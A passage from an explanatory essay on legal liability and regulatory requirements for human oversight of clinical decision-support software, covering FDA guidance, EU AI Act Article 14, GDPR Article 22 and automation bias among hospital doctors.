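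In the conventional case, the patient's lawyer would probably focus on the doctor and her employer. An expert could say that a competent doctor checks the drain when blood pressure falls after bowel surgery, whatever the software shows. The patient would also have to show that an earlier operation would have saved her kidneys. The software's maker could reply that the score was only one piece of evidence and that the doctor had better evidence available.

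If the software had instead reported bleeding and the doctor had still treated sepsis, Bernstein and colleagues' results suggest that the claim against her would be stronger. The maker would have no wrong advice to defend.

The integrative case gives the patient more evidence against the maker and the hospital. A log might show that the software requested a lactate test but no information about the drain. It might also show that the doctor approved the draft 20 seconds after opening it, which would count heavily against her unless she could prove that 30 other drafts were waiting. The doctor's lawyer would want the hospital's staffing records as well as the software's log.

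If an automated system makes an error and no employee was negligent, the patient loses the easiest claim, which is that the hospital is liable for its employee's negligence. The patient must instead prove that the hospital itself was careless or that the product was defective. Lawton and colleagues note that English law might one day treat such a system as part of the clinical team and attribute its conduct to the company or hospital that "employs" it. Courts would then have to decide whether to compare it with a reasonable clinician or with a reasonable AI system. A company that argued for a lower standard than the clinician's would be admitting that its product was worse than a doctor, and few hospitals would want to buy it.

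Leaving the doctor out may therefore be fairer to the doctor but worse for the patient, unless someone has agreed in advance to pay. Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for insurance in which clinicians and software companies pool the risk. Depending on its terms, the scheme could compensate the patient without a long argument over whether the doctor, the hospital or the software caused the delay. To keep an incentive for safety, the insurer would need to charge more for software with a worse record, so hospitals would have to report missed diagnoses even when nobody sues.

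## Human control and what regulators require of the clinician

Regulators try to prevent errors, whereas courts decide who pays after an error has harmed someone. Regulators often rely on a clinician who can check the software's output and refuse it. How much this protects surgical patients depends on whether the junior doctor on duty at night can actually do this.

### What meaningful human control asks for

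Braun and colleagues use "meaningful human control" to mean that people keep the authority to decide, though they admit that the concept is still fuzzy. Their basic demand is that people supervise, think through and approve important clinical choices, such as treatments, the allocation of resources and the weighing of risks, though software may help them decide. Control should also begin before the software reaches a ward. For example, a regulator could approve a product only if there is evidence that it reliably improves patients' outcomes.

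Conventional and integrative software can meet this standard. An automated system that chooses a treatment seems to fail it, unless the choice is too minor to count as important or setting the system's limits counts as approval. A doctor has a good claim to be in control when she sets the targets of an intensive care ventilator and watches the patient, but almost none when her name appears on a prescription renewal she never saw.

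Many policies require only a "human in the loop", a person placed between the software's output and its effect on the patient. The common objection is that nobody has defined that person's task, a question Salloch and Eriksen raise in their paper's title. On the surgical ward, the human in the loop could be a doctor who examines the patient or one who clicks "approve" on a queue of drafts. Braun and colleagues add that expecting a clinician to second-guess software becomes less plausible as the software draws on more data.

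A hospital could define the doctor's task. Before approving antibiotics for suspected sepsis, for instance, she might have to examine the patient, consider at least one other cause and record what she found. She would need to know what data the software used and how often it is wrong for patients like hers. She would also need to be skilled enough to recognise a bleed without a prompt, and to have the power to cancel the order before the nurse gives the drug.

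The clinician's need for time is easier to overlook. If a proper check takes four minutes and the software sends her 60 drafts in a night, she needs four hours for checking alone. She also needs to know that refusing the software's advice won't count against her. Penda Health ranked clinicians by how often they left alerts unresolved. Such a ranking may improve care when the alerts are right, but it also makes wrong alerts harder to ignore.

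### The American test of independent review

In the United States, much depends on whether software counts as a medical device, because the FDA regulates devices. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support from the definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance on how the agency interprets the exclusion. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

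1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern such as a continuous glucose trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives her recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables her to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

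The first criterion keeps the automated eye test and any software that reads X-rays under device regulation. A few blood pressure readings taken on ward rounds generally don't count as a pattern. Warnings about drug interactions can meet all four criteria, so the alert about heparin and anticoagulant tablets could fall outside device regulation.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language who the software is for, what data it needs, how they developed it and how it performed in clinical studies. The FDA also recommends that the software display relevant information for each patient and flag missing or unexpected data. Makers may use another approach if it also allows independent review. The doctor doesn't need to be able to reproduce the calculation, and a summary of the method may be enough even when the algorithm is complex or proprietary.

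Suppose a program shows the junior doctor the temperature, pulse and blood pressure it used, and states that there is no lactate result and that its makers tested it mainly in intensive care. This gives her good reasons for caution. But the program won't list the drain as missing if it never uses information about drains. The FDA wants recommendations to rest on inputs that omit nothing material, and blood in a drain is arguably material. No maker can anticipate every bedside finding that might matter, though, so the doctor could review the whole basis of the recommendation and still not know what it leaves out.

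### What the FDA changed in January 2026

According to Mondaq's *Developers Take Note FDA Issues Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance*, the FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a single specific output or addressed a time-critical decision. The agency published a new version of the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January.

The FDA still thinks that a single specific output fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other requirements. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another lists possible diagnoses but may give only one when the alternatives are highly improbable.

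This spares doctors from lists padded with poor options, but the software may be wrong about which options are poor. If it wrongly treats bleeding as highly improbable, the junior doctor will see only "sepsis" on the list and may not think to check the drain.

Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, explain that the agency no longer considers whether a decision is time-critical under the third criterion, but still does under the fourth. A doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. An alarm for sepsis or stroke therefore remains a device, even if it uses only ordinary notes and test results. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach to such software has not changed.

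Covington also points out that the FDA has not explained when a decision becomes time-critical. The agency's examples are useful only for extreme cases. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events may escape enforcement, while one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours may not. The antibiotic program is harder to classify because a doctor could use it for a mild chest infection or for the surgical patient, whose blood pressure is falling.

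The FDA worries about urgency because, it says, automation bias increases when users lack time to consider other information. It cites only one publication in support, from 2004. It could also have cited later experiments showing that clinicians follow wrong advice. There is less evidence that urgency makes this bias worse. In the pathology study, a countdown made participants rely more on the AI but did not increase the number of correct answers they abandoned.

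The FDA's test relies on the clinician as a safeguard, and the agency is more willing to leave software unregulated if she can check its recommendations. But the test concerns whether the maker intends the software to allow that check, and the FDA suggests that developers may need usability testing only in some cases. A drug interaction warning therefore has the same legal status whether doctors study it or dismiss it unread.

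### State rules on medical practice

The FDA goes no further because it regulates products, while the states license doctors and regulate their work. Some states have begun to define what a clinician must do when using AI. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they review the records it creates and tell their patients they are using it. A 2025 Illinois law on psychotherapy bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan AI drafts.

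In 2026, by contrast, Utah allowed pilot programs in which software will renew or write prescriptions with less and less review by doctors. Its agreements specify how many cases a doctor must check and when, which is more precise than a general duty to review. The Texas and Illinois laws cover every case but set no minimum time or depth for the review. A doctor who approved a draft 20 seconds after opening it might therefore comply, although a medical board could still find her careless.

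### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

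Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions, as conventional and integrative support do. But awareness alone is a weak remedy, since physicians in one trial did badly with flawed recommendations even after 20 hours of training on AI. A maker would probably achieve more by marking every unexamined finding on the screen than by only adding a warning to the manual.

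*EU AI Act Human Oversight* explains that Article 26(2) also makes the hospital, as the organisation using a high-risk system, responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the Act does not specify how much. The maker designs the screen and the hospital decides how many drafts each doctor reviews, so each could blame the other when a tired doctor approves a bad draft.

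Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't require a clinician to approve every output. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the user acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Lawmakers could have required a similar check for diagnoses. Their decision not to is defensible, because waiting for a second person to confirm a stroke alert could harm the patient more than a false alarm would. It also means that an automated system may comply if someone can monitor and stop it, even if nobody reviews the individual case.

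It is unclear how an inspector would tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer has recognised automation bias.

### When the European duties begin

The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a separate date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as those in employment and education. That list also includes the triage of emergency patients, so makers of triage software need to check whether the earlier date applies to them.

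The EU said it made the changes because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess products were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Omnibus also softened the duty on organisations to ensure that their staff understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support that understanding, because lawmakers thought the stricter duty was too heavy, particularly for small companies. The separate duty to assign trained overseers to high-risk systems remains.

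In December 2025, the Commission proposed removing medical devices from the full scope of the AI Act, which would have exempted them from most of these rules. The Parliament and Council rejected this in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*. Under the compromise, the Commission can limit particular duties where medical device law provides equivalent protection.

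The Commission's proposal would also generally place medical software in the lowest risk class, where makers usually certify their own products. The AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk only if an outside body must assess it, so some decision support could fall outside Article 14. The number of products affected would depend on the exceptions, which Gleiss Lutz thinks are so broad that hardly any software might end up in the lowest class.

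### Decisions made solely by software

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, but such a decision can use health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and only with suitable safeguards. A patient who has consented can still contest the decision, give her own view and ask for a human to intervene.

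Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a hospital cannot avoid Article 22 just by having a doctor sign every decision. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Of the rules described here, this comes closest to requiring judgement as well as a signature. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that the researcher Cornelia Kutterer recommends the GDPR as a guide for organisations planning oversight under the AI Act.

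In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice took a related view in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A doctor who weighs a sepsis score against her own examination is in a different position from that lender, but one who treats everyone above the threshold and nobody below it looks quite similar, and a court might one day view her hospital in the same way.

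The right is of limited use to a patient who doesn't know that software made the decision. It is also a poor fit for some automated care. A sedated patient can't consent to a ventilator that adjusts itself, so the hospital would probably argue that the treatment is not solely automated because staff set the targets and watch the patient. That argument seems sound in a well-staffed unit, but less so where one nurse watches 20 screens.

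### The German ethics commission

The German Medical Association's central ethics commission (Zentrale Ethikkommission bei der Bundesärztekammer) takes a stricter position in *Entscheidungsunterstützung ärztlicher Tätigkeit durch Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), a statement it adopted unanimously. The commission holds that only persons can decide or act. In its view, software can support a doctor's decision but cannot make one, because it has no consciousness and doesn't understand language.

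The commission questions whether it would be useful for every doctor to understand the algorithm, since doctors already rely on many technical aids whose workings they hardly know, and it emphasises developers' responsibilities. It also observes that a doctor and the software can both be wrong when they agree, and that disagreement does not show that the doctor treated the patient wrongly. Hospitals that accepted this would find it harder to penalise a doctor merely for overriding the software.

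Braun and colleagues had already criticised the broader view that clinicians keep final responsibility as long as software only supports them. They argue that it forces a choice between giving up useful but opaque tools and rethinking who is responsible. Another weakness of the commission's principle is that it identifies the decision-maker by definition. If the junior doctor approves a draft without reading it, she is still the only person who could have decided. The principle rules out blaming the software, but it can't show that anyone exercised judgement.

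### How the rules apply to the three designs

| Rule | Conventional | Integrative | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's device exclusion | Available for a drug interaction warning, but not for a sepsis alarm | Possible if the software only recommends, shows its basis and is not for urgent decisions | Not available, because no clinician reviews a recommendation |
| Article 14 of the AI Act, for high-risk systems | Doctor must be able to understand and disregard the output | Doctor must also be able to reverse it, for instance by correcting a note | Someone must be able to monitor and stop the system |
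| Article 22 of the GDPR | Usually doesn't apply if the doctor weighs the output herself | May apply if she approves drafts without considering them | Applies to significant decisions, which need explicit consent or a specific law |

None of these rules is based mainly on the distinction between conventional and integrative software. The FDA considers the level of automation, but none of its four criteria depends on who gathered the evidence or wrote the note. A program could start collecting its own data from the record and still qualify for the exclusion, although the doctor would then know less about what it had left out. A program that ordered a lactate test by itself would be harder to describe as only making a recommendation.

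The rules mostly protect the clinician's opportunity to exercise judgement. Their strongest protections are for access to information and, in Europe, the power to override or stop the system. They protect time only indirectly, through the FDA's treatment of urgent decisions and the AI Act's reference to support. None of them expressly protects a doctor whose employer rates her poorly for overriding the software or working slowly. A hospital could therefore comply with the rules and still give its doctors good reasons to approve the software's output without checking it.

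Regulators have some good reasons for not demanding more. They can inspect a product or a training record much more easily than a doctor's thinking, and fully checking every output would use up most of the time the software saves. But they could ask for evidence that the oversight works. A hospital might give its reviewers 100 past cases in which 20 of the software's drafts were wrong, without telling them which. If the reviewers corrected only two of the 20, their approval would be little protection against errors. The hospital would then have to improve the review, or hold the software to the accuracy it would require if no doctor were involved.

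*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the scholar Ben Green's proposal for a similar shift, from human to institutional oversight. An institution would have to justify and evaluate a system before using it, and its plan would need democratic review and approval. On the surgical ward, the hospital would have to show beforehand that the sepsis software was safe for patients recovering from bowel surgery and that doctors had time to check it, but someone would still have to look at the patient's drain.
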